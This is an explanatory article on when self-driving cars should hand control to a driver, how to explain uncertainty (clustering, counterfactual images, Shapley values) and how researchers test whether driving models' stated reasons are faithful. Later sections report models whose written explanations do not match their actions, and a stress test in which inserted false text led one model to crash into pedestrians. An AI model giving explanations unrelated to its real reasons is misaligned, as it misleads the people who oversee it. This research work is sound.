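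Checking the planned path can catch mistakes that an uncertainty score misses. In the encounter where the uncertainty monitor failed to act, the car hit a pedestrian. In the same encounter, AutoAgent0's own check rejected the planned path, held the brake and avoided a collision. Two more traditional safety systems also avoided a collision.

In another encounter, animals were crossing the road, and the uncertainty monitor again did not trigger. One of the traditional systems requested braking in time, but the software used the planner's own ratings to choose between that proposal and the planner's original path, and the original path scored higher. The car braked later and hit the animals.

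### When handing over is safer

These triggers respond to the road and the policy's output, but whether a handover helps also depends on the driver. Let p be the chance of a crash if the system carries on, and q the chance of a crash if it hands over. If a crash has a cost C and interrupting the driver has a cost c, carrying on has an expected cost of pC and handing over one of qC + c. Handing over is better when

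(p − q)C > c

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.02 and c = 0.001C. If the driver is alert and q = 0.005, the left-hand side is 0.015C, which exceeds c, so the car should hand over. If the driver is drowsy and q = 0.025, the left-hand side is −0.005C, so handing over would be worse than carrying on even if c were zero.

The car then has to evaluate a safe stop. Suppose stopping has a 0.008 chance of causing a crash and adds a further penalty of 0.004C for delay and inconvenience.

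| Option | Expected cost, alert driver | Expected cost, drowsy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.020C | 0.020C |
| Hand over | 0.006C | 0.026C |
| Stop safely | 0.012C | 0.012C |

With these numbers, the car should hand over to the alert driver but stop if the driver is drowsy.

Under this rule, a fixed threshold is also wrong because the right threshold depends on the driver. The rule can be rewritten as p > q + c/C, so the car should hand over to the alert driver when the chance of a crash exceeds 0.006, but to the drowsy driver only when it exceeds 0.026. To convert an entropy of 1 bit into a chance of a crash, engineers would first have to find out how often drives with that score ended in one. They would also have to put a value on C, which is partly an ethical choice.

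The chance of a crash after a handover is hard to estimate. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation, or may only be doing as asked. The car still has to decide whether to keep preparing the driver, request the transfer or stay in control.

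*Driver-WM* (2026) similarly argues that monitoring can show whether a driver is attentive now, but not how they will react to the car's next manoeuvre. Also, of two drivers with the same predicted takeover time, one may take control smoothly while the other oversteers. The paper proposes simulating the driver's posture, hand movements and attention in advance.

The car's own actions can change q too. An early request gives the driver time to look around, which should lower q, but a request 1.2 seconds before a crash could make q higher than p. Failure predictors often detect the danger only that late. Feng points out that questions to the driver also take time and attention, so the car should ask one only if the answer is likely to improve its decision enough to justify them.

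Under Regulation No. 157, the car requests a takeover if the driver seems unavailable, whereas under this rule, seeming unavailable counts against a handover. The two are compatible because the request is only meant to get the driver's attention, and the car can still stop if nobody responds.

If a car did follow such a rule, the driver's state would be part of the true reason for the handover. Suppose fog raises p to 0.02 and the car hands over because the driver is alert, but would have stopped if the driver had been drowsy. The message "Fog ahead" would explain why the car didn't carry on, but not why it chose the driver over a safe stop. The data recorder's entry, "unplanned event", wouldn't explain that choice either, and investigators would need the car's estimates of both p and q to reconstruct the decision.

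## Turning an uncertainty score into a reason

Suppose a learned policy hands over control when its uncertainty score passes 0.50, and the score has just reached 0.65. The log contains a faithful reason for the takeover request, which is that the score passed the threshold, but a driver needs a reason more like "low sun".

A car could explain a handover more easily if it recorded its uncertainties separately. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) recommends attaching each uncertainty to a particular statement or prediction, because a single confidence score can hide the source of the uncertainty. For example, a car might record only 30% confidence in its estimate of where the left lane line is, which would supply much of the explanation. A network that maps images directly to a path may contain no such statements, so researchers have looked for ways to recover the reason afterwards.

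### Grouping failures and naming the groups

In *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes proposed replacing the generic alarm with a short description of the danger. Their software needs a model of the car and its surroundings, a reward function that rates how well a drive turns out, and a list of terms such as "lorry ahead" or "lane free".

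The software picks many control inputs at random and simulates where each one leads. It sorts the simulated runs into groups with similar rewards, then counts the runs in each group to estimate how likely that outcome is. It treats a group that is both likely and low in reward as a probable failure, and looks for the shortest combination of terms that describes it. If 300 of 1,000 runs end badly, and all 300 have a lorry ahead and no free lane, the description would be "lorry ahead, no free lane".

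The weakness of this method is that it groups runs by reward, so a group can include failures with different causes. A run that drifts out of its lane because of glare and one that hits a stopped car in fog may score equally badly and be grouped together. The shortest label might then be "low sun or fog", or something unhelpful that the runs happen to share. Conditions present from the start also can't distinguish failures from successes. If the car is already in fog, for example, all 1,000 runs have fog. Finally, the label can only use terms from the list.

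In this design, the predicted failure also triggers the request for human control, so the label describes the actual reason for the request. If a separate uncertainty score triggered the request, the same label would only be a guess about what had raised the score.

Tabrez and colleagues planned to test messages that gave the object causing the danger, its direction, both in a short phrase, or both in a full sentence. They expected the short phrase with both to work best because the full sentence would take longer to hear. The paper reports no results from these experiments.

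Engineers could group recorded failures in a similar way, with more time and better data than a moving car has. Forty takeovers on westbound roads in the evening would point strongly to low sun. The car could then compare each new situation with the named groups, but it would need a way to reject poor matches so that it doesn't give a new kind of failure the name of the nearest old one.

### Finding the smallest change that would remove the doubt

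Another approach looks for changes to the camera image that would remove the network's uncertainty. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues developed this method in *Getting a CLUE* (2020) for neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty. They explain the uncertainty rather than the prediction because an uncertain prediction may well be wrong and may depend on chance details of training, such as the network's random starting weights.

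The method takes the uncertain input x₀, a measure of uncertainty H and a generative model, which is a second network that produces realistic inputs from a short list of numbers z. The software adjusts z to minimise

H(x(z)) + λ d(x(z), x₀)

where x(z) is the generated input, d measures how far it differs from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The result is a similar input about which the network is more confident, and the explanation is whatever changed. For the foggy motorway, it might be a picture of the same road without the glare. The generative model keeps the picture realistic. Without it, the search can end in a pattern of specks that makes the network confident but means nothing to a person.

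Antorán and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict when a network will be uncertain. They showed machine-learning students one case in which the network was uncertain and one in which it was certain, then asked whether it would be certain about a third. Students were right 82% of the time when this method had generated the certain case, 62% when other people had chosen it, 62% when it was chosen at random, and 53% when a simpler mathematical method had produced it. Drivers need a similar skill to know when to trust a car. But only ten students saw each version, and they studied tables with no more than seven entries rather than road scenes.

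The answer also depends on how the software measures a small change. Suppose the score is 0.10 with neither fog nor glare, 0.20 with fog alone, 0.45 with glare alone and 0.65 with both. These numbers are invented. The software adds a penalty for the size of the change and picks the lowest total:

| Change to the image | Score left | Total if removing fog costs 0.30 and glare 0.10 | Total if removing fog costs 0.05 and glare 0.40 |
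|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Remove fog | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Remove glare | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Remove both | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The explanation is glare under one set of penalties and fog under the other, although the policy and the road are the same. A measure that counts changed pixels would probably favour glare, because fog covers the whole image.

A weak generative model can mislead too. Antorán and colleagues found that when the model couldn't reproduce a detail of a handwritten digit, the explanation highlighted that detail even though it hadn't caused the uncertainty. In a driving system, the software might highlight a strip of repaired tarmac for the same reason. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds that the original method is slow and has no framework for handling several different explanations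 of the same input. The output is also a picture, so the system still needs a way to put the difference into words.

### Dividing the score between causes

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) divides the uncertainty among the features of the input. Explaining the car's action would not explain its uncertainty. Suppose the bend in the road determines how far the car steers, while fog determines how uncertain it is. An explanation of the steering would attribute it entirely to the bend and leave out the fog.

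Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among players according to what each one adds. What a player adds can depend on who joined earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. Here the players are fog and glare, and the joint result is the uncertainty score.

If fog comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20. If it comes after glare, it raises the score from 0.45 to 0.65. Averaging the two orders for each condition gives

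fog = ½[(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.65 − 0.45)] = 0.15

glare = ½[(0.45 − 0.10) + (0.65 − 0.20)] = 0.40

Fog and glare together raise the uncertainty score by 0.55, from 0.10 to 0.65. Fog alone adds 0.10 and glare alone adds 0.35, so the remaining 0.10 appears only when both are present, perhaps because fog scatters the sunlight. The method splits this 0.10 equally between them.

A correct total doesn't show that the explanation is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to add up pass this check trivially. A different split, such as 0.40 for fog and 0.15 for glare, would also add up to 0.55.

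For d features, the contribution of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S count. Two conditions require four scores and ten require 1,024. With 40 features, according to Watson and colleagues, there are over 500 billion sets to consider. Software can sample them, but covering 90% of the total weight still takes more than half of the sets.

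The car has measured only one of the four scores in the example, the 0.65. To get the others, it needs three more images of the same road: one without the fog, one without the glare and one with neither. A simulator or an image-editing network would have to supply them. If an edited image looks artificial, the editing itself may add to the policy's uncertainty. The software can work on pixels instead, and Watson and colleagues used it to highlight the parts of handwritten digits that made a network uncertain. But the same pixel can show different things in different images, so the result still isn't a reason a driver could use.

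Watson and colleagues also tested the method on film reviews and tables of data. In one review, the doubt came from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained." When they added noise to one column of a table, the method correctly traced the extra uncertainty to that column. None of the tests involved driving, but a car would need roughly this ability to identify a faulty sensor.

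### Why two attributions can disagree

The calculation for fog and glare started from a clear day. Watson and colleagues start from an average over a set of reference data, which can change how much each condition contributes. Suppose 90% of the reference drives have fog and 10% have glare, independently of each other. The average score is then about 0.23. Measured from that average, glare still contributes 0.40, but fog contributes only about 0.02 because it is normal in those drives, so a message built from these figures would leave fog out.

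Random sampling can also change how an attribution method ranks features. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods repeatedly on the same wine data with different random numbers. The rankings from sampled Shapley values were almost unrelated from one run to the next, with a correlation of about 0.01. For methods that follow the network's internal calculations, the correlation was at least 0.96. The researchers then moved one feature far outside its usual range, which should have raised its rank, but with sampled Shapley values its rank fell on average.

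Schiller and colleagues measured how much explanations varied between versions of a network, but they did not test the method used by Watson and colleagues. On images of digits, the altered patches fell in the ranking with every method tested. Schiller and colleagues expected sampled Shapley values to do badly because the theory behind their approach does not cover these values. Still, engineers should at least run an attribution twice before displaying its result.

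Planned paths add a difficulty because their parts depend on one another. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) extend the Shapley approach to such outputs in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*. If the errors in two positions on a path follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.92, the uncertainty about the pair is about 1.35 bits lower than if the errors were unrelated, because knowing one position reveals a lot about the other. Neither position is more certain by itself, so an attribution that examined each one separately would give no credit to a condition that affected only the correlation. Koenen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and on data about bicycle hire and electricity use.

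### What a four-second message should name

A four-second message at 150 words a minute has room for ten words. Glare accounts for nearly three-quarters of the rise in the score, so the obvious message is "Take over. Low sun."

But glare alone gives a score of 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.50. The car would have carried on if either the fog or the glare had been absent. If a handover counts as 1 and no handover as 0, only fog and glare together produce a 1, so the Shapley method gives them half each. Glare did most to raise the score, but the handover needed both. As Koenen and colleagues note, dividing a different quantity answers a different question.

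The message should therefore name both glare and fog: "Take over. Low sun and fog." This takes 2.4 seconds. Glare comes first because a driver who looks up will see the fog anyway, but may not suspect that the sun is affecting the camera. Three of the remaining words could add "lane markings unclear", provided the software has checked that the policy's uncertainty concerns the lane.

If the explanation can name only one cause, glare is the better choice. The driver would learn to expect trouble in low sun, where the score is already 0.45 and slightly stronger glare could push it over the threshold. Naming only fog would lead the driver to expect trouble in conditions where the score is just 0.20.

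### What one word leaves out

*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the information researchers can extract from a model, the explanation they make from it, and what the interface shows. Information can be lost at each stage. For example, scores of 0.40 for glare and 0.15 for fog might become "mostly glare, partly fog", and then "low sun". A driver who sees only "low sun" can't tell whether the sun was the whole cause or just the largest part of it.

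Giving a single cause as the reason leaves out more when many small causes add up. Suppose ten conditions, including a wet road, worn markings and spray from a lorry, together raise the score from 0.10 to 0.60. The wet road contributes most, at 0.08. If the contributions are additive, the score on a dry road would have been 0.52, still high enough for the car to hand over. A message that named the wet road would correctly identify the largest cause, but that cause did not change the decision.

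A broader term can cover more of the causes. "Poor visibility" covers both fog and glare, though a driver in fog will probably take it to mean fog. Naming the consequence may work better, such as "lane markings unclear" if all ten conditions make the lane hard to detect. The log should still record each condition's contribution, so that the car can list the main causes after the journey.

### Training a model to state the reason

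A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and driving actions, so engineers could try to train it to explain its own handovers. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained such a model on takeovers, although they wanted it to drive better and not to hand over. In a simulator, a rule-based program watched the model drive and took control for 2.5 seconds if one of three things happened:

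- the program would have slowed down behind another vehicle, but the model had not reacted for half a second
- the car would hit something within a second if nothing changed speed
- the car was stuck in dense traffic because it had missed chances to change lanes

The researchers used these conditions to rewrite the model's training text. For a predicted collision, they replaced an instruction to decelerate and stay behind a vehicle with one to stop now to avoid a collision. They also attached the new text to the second before each takeover, so that the model would learn to give the warning early.

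The model's overall driving score rose from 84.8 to 89.7, and its average time to collision increased by about 12%. The rewritten text accounted for only part of these gains. In the first round of training, it added half a point to the driving score but slightly lowered the share of routes completed without a violation. Extending the text to cover the second before the takeover raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds.

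This training provides only a narrow range of reasons for a handover. If low sun hid the lane markings and the car drifted towards a lorry, the label would record a collision but not the sun. Engineers could add "low sun" to the labels only if they already knew which failures it had caused, which is what they wanted to learn from the model.

The rule-based program also had complete information from the simulator, while the model had only a front camera view. When a label refers to something the camera can't see, the model can only learn to guess. It may produce sentences that are fluent and usually suitable but unrelated to its own uncertainty. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the text matched what caused the model's actions.

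### Taking the reason from the planner

In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) generate text from the records of the program that chose the motion. (This is a different Gao from the one who trained a model on takeovers.) They ran three rule-based planners in simulation and recorded each planner's internal state at every step: which rules were active, which candidate paths it considered and why it chose one of them. Software then converts the record into text with four parts: the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision.

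In one example, a car travelling at 4.3 metres per second approaches a red light. The explanation states that the light is 11.6 metres away, that the car needs 12.9 metres and that it should slow down at 0.28 metres per second squared. These numbers come from the calculation that made the planner brake, so the explanation is faithful to the planner.

The researchers next trained a vision-language-action model to write this kind of text before producing a path. With three cameras, its average error over a three-second path was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for a model trained on paths alone. The share of paths that missed by more than a set limit fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. A concise version of the text gave most of the improvement.

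The trained model imitates the planners' text and paths rather than running their rules, and it could learn the two separately. For example, it might write about a red light because similar scenes came with that sentence, but slow down because of the brake lights ahead. The reasoning is tied to the motion "by construction", as Gao and colleagues put it, only in the planners' examples. The smaller errors show that the text helped the model learn, but they don't show that any particular sentence determined a path. The tests also compared the model's paths with the planners' paths without ever letting the model drive.

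The records contain gaps, traffic lights and candidate paths, but nothing about fog, glare or a network's uncertainty. To explain handovers, engineers could keep a real rule-based planner in the car and request a takeover whenever every candidate path failed a safety check. The record would show which check each path had failed, and "No safe path found" would be a faithful reason. But if glare had hidden a lorry, the record would accurately reflect the planner's input, which would wrongly show an empty road.

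### When the cause is unknown

Most of these methods produce an answer whether or not they have found the cause. The Shapley calculation divides the score among whatever conditions are on the list, and a trained model nearly always writes a sentence. The car therefore needs a rule for when to withhold a reason.

Suppose the score is 0.70 in fog and glare, and editing both out of the image lowers it only to 0.55, which is still high enough to trigger a handover. Something missing from the list of conditions was therefore enough to cause the request. The contributions of fog and glare account for only the other 0.15, so software that relies on them alone could still report the larger one as the reason. One sensible rule is to name the listed conditions only if removing all of them would bring the score below the threshold.

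If the system cannot identify the cause of its uncertainty, "Take over. Cause unknown" can be the right message. It is accurate, whereas a guessed cause such as fog could lead the driver to concentrate on the fog and ignore everything else, or to believe wrongly that the system cannot handle fog. If several networks disagree strongly, the car might display "Unfamiliar situation", which describes the kind of doubt without inventing a cause.

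However, the driver doesn't learn where to look or when the problem might return. The Tesla driver whose car reported only a "system error" had a similar problem. If such messages were common, drivers might ignore them or stop using the system.

There is some evidence that people respond well to a machine that displays its uncertainty. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) describes a field study of a street robot that showed information about its uncertainty inside a peephole. Passers-by helped the robot 29 times, and in 27 cases they had looked inside and read the information first. Some laughed, and four people cleared the robot's path. But these figures cover only people who chose to help. Those people also had time to read and look around, while a driver at 100 km/h has less time and more at stake.

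### Using only triggers that can be named

Engineers could avoid the problem by not using an overall uncertainty score as a trigger. The car would hand over only when a named quantity crossed a limit, such as the density of the fog, the height of the sun or its confidence in the lane lines. Every request would then come with a faithful reason. Drivers could learn the list of triggers, investigators could check it against the log, and manufacturers could declare it to the authorities as Regulation No. 157 requires. Fog and sun would be good first choices, because *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* found that fog density and the sun's height were the weather factors that most affected object detection in simulation.

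However, separate limits can miss combinations. In the example, neither fog nor glare alone justifies a handover, so a car that checked them one at a time would keep driving with a score of 0.65. Engineers could write a rule for fog with glare, but ten conditions form 45 pairs, and some failures happen only when three conditions occur together.

A list also misses situations that nobody thought of. In one run of the same simulation study, there was no cloud, rain or fog, and the sun was 23 degrees above the horizon, so no weather trigger would have responded. But a parked ambulance partly hid a stop sign, and the car, travelling at 30 mph, recognised the sign dangerously late. Engineers could add "partly hidden sign" to the list, but the car can apply that rule only once it has noticed the sign.

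Engineers would do best to use named triggers wherever possible and keep the uncertainty score as a backup that displays "Cause unknown", since missing a failure is worse than asking for help without giving a reason. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* similarly proposes that robots seek help when none of their available actions has adequate support, a condition that doesn't require naming a cause.

The backup would not catch every failure, but each unexplained request would leave a recording. If engineers later found that forty of these requests involved partly hidden signs, they could add a trigger for some of those cases and give the next driver a reason.

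## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

A driver can't tell from the message "Low sun and fog" whether low sun and fog caused the handover. If engineers wrote the trigger as a rule, they can compare the message with the log. With a learned policy, they have to change the message or the scene, run the system again and see what else changes.

Researchers have developed these experiments mainly on vision-language-action models, which write a few sentences describing the scene and explaining why the car brakes, steers or carries on, and then produce a path. Reasons for a handover need a slightly different test, but the driving results show how far engineers can trust this kind of text.

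*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 171 papers on reasoning in automated driving and reports no experiments of its own. It warns against confusing three properties. A reason is grounded if it describes the scene correctly, and action-faithful if the car's action depends on it. The third property is whether the car then drives safely. For example, a system may correctly mention a pedestrian without the remark affecting the car's path, or it may brake on an empty motorway because it wrongly mentioned one.

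### Comparing reasons with human labels

The easiest test measures how often a model gives the reason a person would give. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to choose among four actions and 21 reasons. The paper's score gives credit only when the action and the reason both match the dataset's labels, and it accepts 33 action-reason pairings.

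A high score shows that the reasons are plausible, but they may not be why the network acted. Suppose the network stops because the car in front has its brake lights on, but gives the red traffic light as its reason. If the label for that scene is "stop, traffic light", its answer is scored as fully correct. In this design, the network also chooses the action before feeding it into the part that selects the reason, so the reason can't have influenced the action.

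### Changing the words

If a model writes its reasoning before it computes a path, researchers can pause it after the reasoning, replace the text and let it continue with the same images. Suppose the model has written that it will stop for a pedestrian, and they change this to "the road is clear." If the car still stops in the same place, the original sentence did not cause the stop.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four models: AutoVLA, ORION, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 recorded driving events from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

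A network may react to any change in its text, even a harmless one. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

The path change is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. To compare models, the researchers expressed each effect as a percentage of the change from blanking the cameras. The ORION figures below come from DriveLM and the others from PhysicalAI-AV.

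| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to the loss of normal text than to a change in its meaning. Reversing the decision in ORION's text moved its path no more than rewording the same decision did. For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the reasoning had almost no effect, but all three changes of meaning moved its path.

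Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak, partly because even the most influential change to the reasoning's meaning had only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh comparison, since a car without images has lost most of its information about the road. The same change in meaning moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres more than the paraphrase did, which could matter a great deal beside a pedestrian.

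In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between ORION and Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator. They took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. The inserted text changed ORION's planned path, apparently regardless of what the text meant.

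With Alpamayo-1.5, the planned path changed in line with the meaning of the inserted text. A false statement about a pedestrian or car ahead shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. After 5.9 seconds of simulated driving, the false statement about a car had left the vehicle 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. When Nguyen and colleagues reinserted each model's own text unchanged, the planned path did not change at all, so the insertion itself did not cause these effects.

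This is some of the best evidence that a driving model can act on the reasons it writes. But NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real-world images, and a model that has trouble interpreting simulated ones may rely more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits. ORION's training data came from the same simulator, so it didn't have this disadvantage.

Alpamayo-R1 reacted a third to a fifth as strongly as Alpamayo-1.5. NVIDIA gave the newer model extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, partly to make its actions match its reasoning. It is unclear how much of the gap this training explains. Manalu and colleagues describe the training as the only difference between the two models, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, the newer one also contains a stronger vision-language model and learned from more data.

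In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) got a different result for Alpamayo-1.5. They replaced its reasoning with texts that called for conflicting manoeuvres, and its path did not change. They tried this on only one scene, so the larger experiments deserve more weight. Still, an average effect of 19% is compatible with the text making no difference in many scenes.

In one experiment, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained a planner on reasoning that the model had generated itself. The planner scored well, but much worse once the researchers removed its textual priors (the background information it received as text). It had evidently relied on them more than on the reasoning. Manalu and colleagues point out that such experiments compare differently trained models, so they can't show whether a particular model's path depends on what it has written.

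A model can also fail the editing test and still give faithful reasons. If engineers changed the message on a rule-based car's display, the car would still make the takeover request. But the original message would be faithful if the software had copied it from the rule that triggered the request. The editing test shows only whether the text affects the decision. If it doesn't, people should believe the text only if it is linked to the decision in some other way.

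### When the words override the cameras

A close link between text and action has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on Alpamayo-1.5's simulated road and repeatedly inserted text with a description of the road as clear and an instruction to accelerate. Without this text, the car stopped every time.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
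| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | None |

The text overrode the images when the obstacle was small, but not when it filled the lane. Models can also make such errors on their own. On a quiet suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, got stuck, and failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When the researchers inserted the instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The imaginary obstacles were probably the real reason it had stopped, so its explanation was faithful even though it described the road incorrectly.

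ORION described things that weren't there more often, in 50% to 72% of its texts when a pedestrian was in its lane, depending on the distance. These errors were less likely to affect the path because the meaning of the text had so little influence on it. Nguyen and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. They suggest that a safe design may have to detect false statements before they reach the part that computes the path, or limit how much the text can change the path.

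### Comparing the words with the path

A simpler check is whether the car makes the move described in its text. Manalu and colleagues selected the scenes in which a model generated text announcing a move to the left or right, then recorded which side its path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
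| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The two Alpamayo models did about as well as chance, although changing the meaning of its text had moved Alpamayo-1.5's path more than any other model's. Perhaps its text influences speed more than direction, which would fit the simulator results. The measure may also misjudge small movements. If the car nudges left to pass a parked van on a road that bends right, its path may still end on the right.

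AutoVLA's good result doesn't prove faithfulness either. The model receives a driving instruction along with the images, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without either influencing the other. In the simulator, ORION's stated speed changes matched its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance, which was the best result of the three models. Yet shuffling its words had little effect.

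*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) extends this check to the whole chain of reasoning. It tests whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues show that faithful reasoning, as they define it, would pass all five checks. But a model could also compute its path some other way and then write a consistent account of it, so passing is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

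They then trained a model to be more consistent by rewarding it whenever a second network, called Pinocchio, judged the links sound. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61% of this model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, though its average path error was about 4% higher. The improvement may be overstated because Google's Gemini both supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and judged the final results. In a small trial, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the check.

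### Removing what the reason names

Researchers can also change the scene instead of the text. If a model's stated reason for moving right is a stopped truck, they erase the truck from the images and run the model again. If the model is faithful, the new explanation should not include the truck, and the path should also change unless something else requires the same manoeuvre.

Manalu and colleagues edited 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA out of the images. Their software also removed shadows and reflections, since a red glow on the road could still reveal a removed car. The team checked the edited images by eye and discarded any with visible traces of the object or obvious faults.

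None of the three models kept citing an object after it was removed, which shows that their text responds to the images. But the path did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text described a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

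If a model changes its planned path when an object is removed from the picture, that doesn't prove the object was the reason, because the model might have reacted to any change in the picture. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this with accident videos. They trained models to explain what would have prevented the accident before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Masking the object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as masking an irrelevant one. People changed their decisions only when the cause was masked.

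The training mostly made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, went from 22% to 46% correct in cases where it should have stopped, but fell from 59% to 45% in cases where it should have kept going. Anyone who looked only at the dangerous cases could easily have mistaken this caution for better understanding.

A removal test therefore needs a control:

effect of the stated cause = changes after removing it − changes after removing something irrelevant

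As an invented example, suppose that removing the named object changes a model's decision in 40% of scenes, and removing a parked car on the far side of the road changes it in 35%. Only the difference of five percentage points would then be due to the named object in particular.

Chembu and colleagues divide what the camera sees into three classes. A green light that lets the car proceed is active, because the car would behave differently without it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because the pedestrian has no effect yet but could have one within half a second. A van parked out of the way is a distractor. Distractors make the best controls, because removing a dormant object, such as a pedestrian who might step out, could reasonably change a cautious car's plan.

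The same study also tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what was affecting the car in real scenes. The best model answered 71% correctly, compared with 46% for guessing, and Alpamayo-1.5 managed 37%. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may explain some of the scores below chance. Models that answered well did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1, but with 13 models only a correlation beyond about 0.55 in either direction would be statistically significant, so a moderate link could exist.

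Researchers can reverse the removal test by adding a hazard. Foutter and colleagues edited 66 driving scenes to include dangers such as fires, falling cyclists and vehicles on the wrong side of the road. They counted a success only if the model identified the hazard in its reasoning and adjusted its path accordingly. The model trained for consistency succeeded in about five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in about three (4.6%). The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. The low success rates are more informative than the difference, although none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training.

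In any test that edits images, the model may react to the strangeness of the picture, so Tang and colleagues recommend edits that leave a realistic scene. They also warn against expecting too exact a response. If the text changes from "keep going" to "yield", the car should give way, but more than one set of points along its path would be correct.

### Changing the image slightly

Researchers can test an explanation by making small changes to the image that should not affect the reason for the action. If the system's path changes but its explanation stays the same, something the explanation does not mention has influenced the path.

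*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study, *Say the same, act differently*, which found that small changes to the image altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, in some cases enough to cause a collision. The model's explanations stayed the same, so an engineer who monitored only the text would have had no warning.

The finding shows that the explanation can omit something that influenced the action. It doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary roads, where small changes that cause a crash may be rare. It also doesn't prove that the explanation was false before the change. A car might have been following its lane for the stated reason until a disturbance affected its path in some other way.

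When engineers apply this test to a handover, they should look for small changes to the image that cause large changes in the score, not just changes that cross the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a tiny change can raise the score from 0.49 to 0.51 and trigger a request. Fog and glare might explain both scores equally well, so an unchanged message would not suggest that the message is unfaithful.

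### Language models outside driving

Vision-language-action models inherit much of their ability to explain from language models, where researchers have found similar problems. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which hidden cues shifted a model's answers by up to 36% without appearing in its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues cite work from 2025 that also found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings, where no one had planted a misleading cue.

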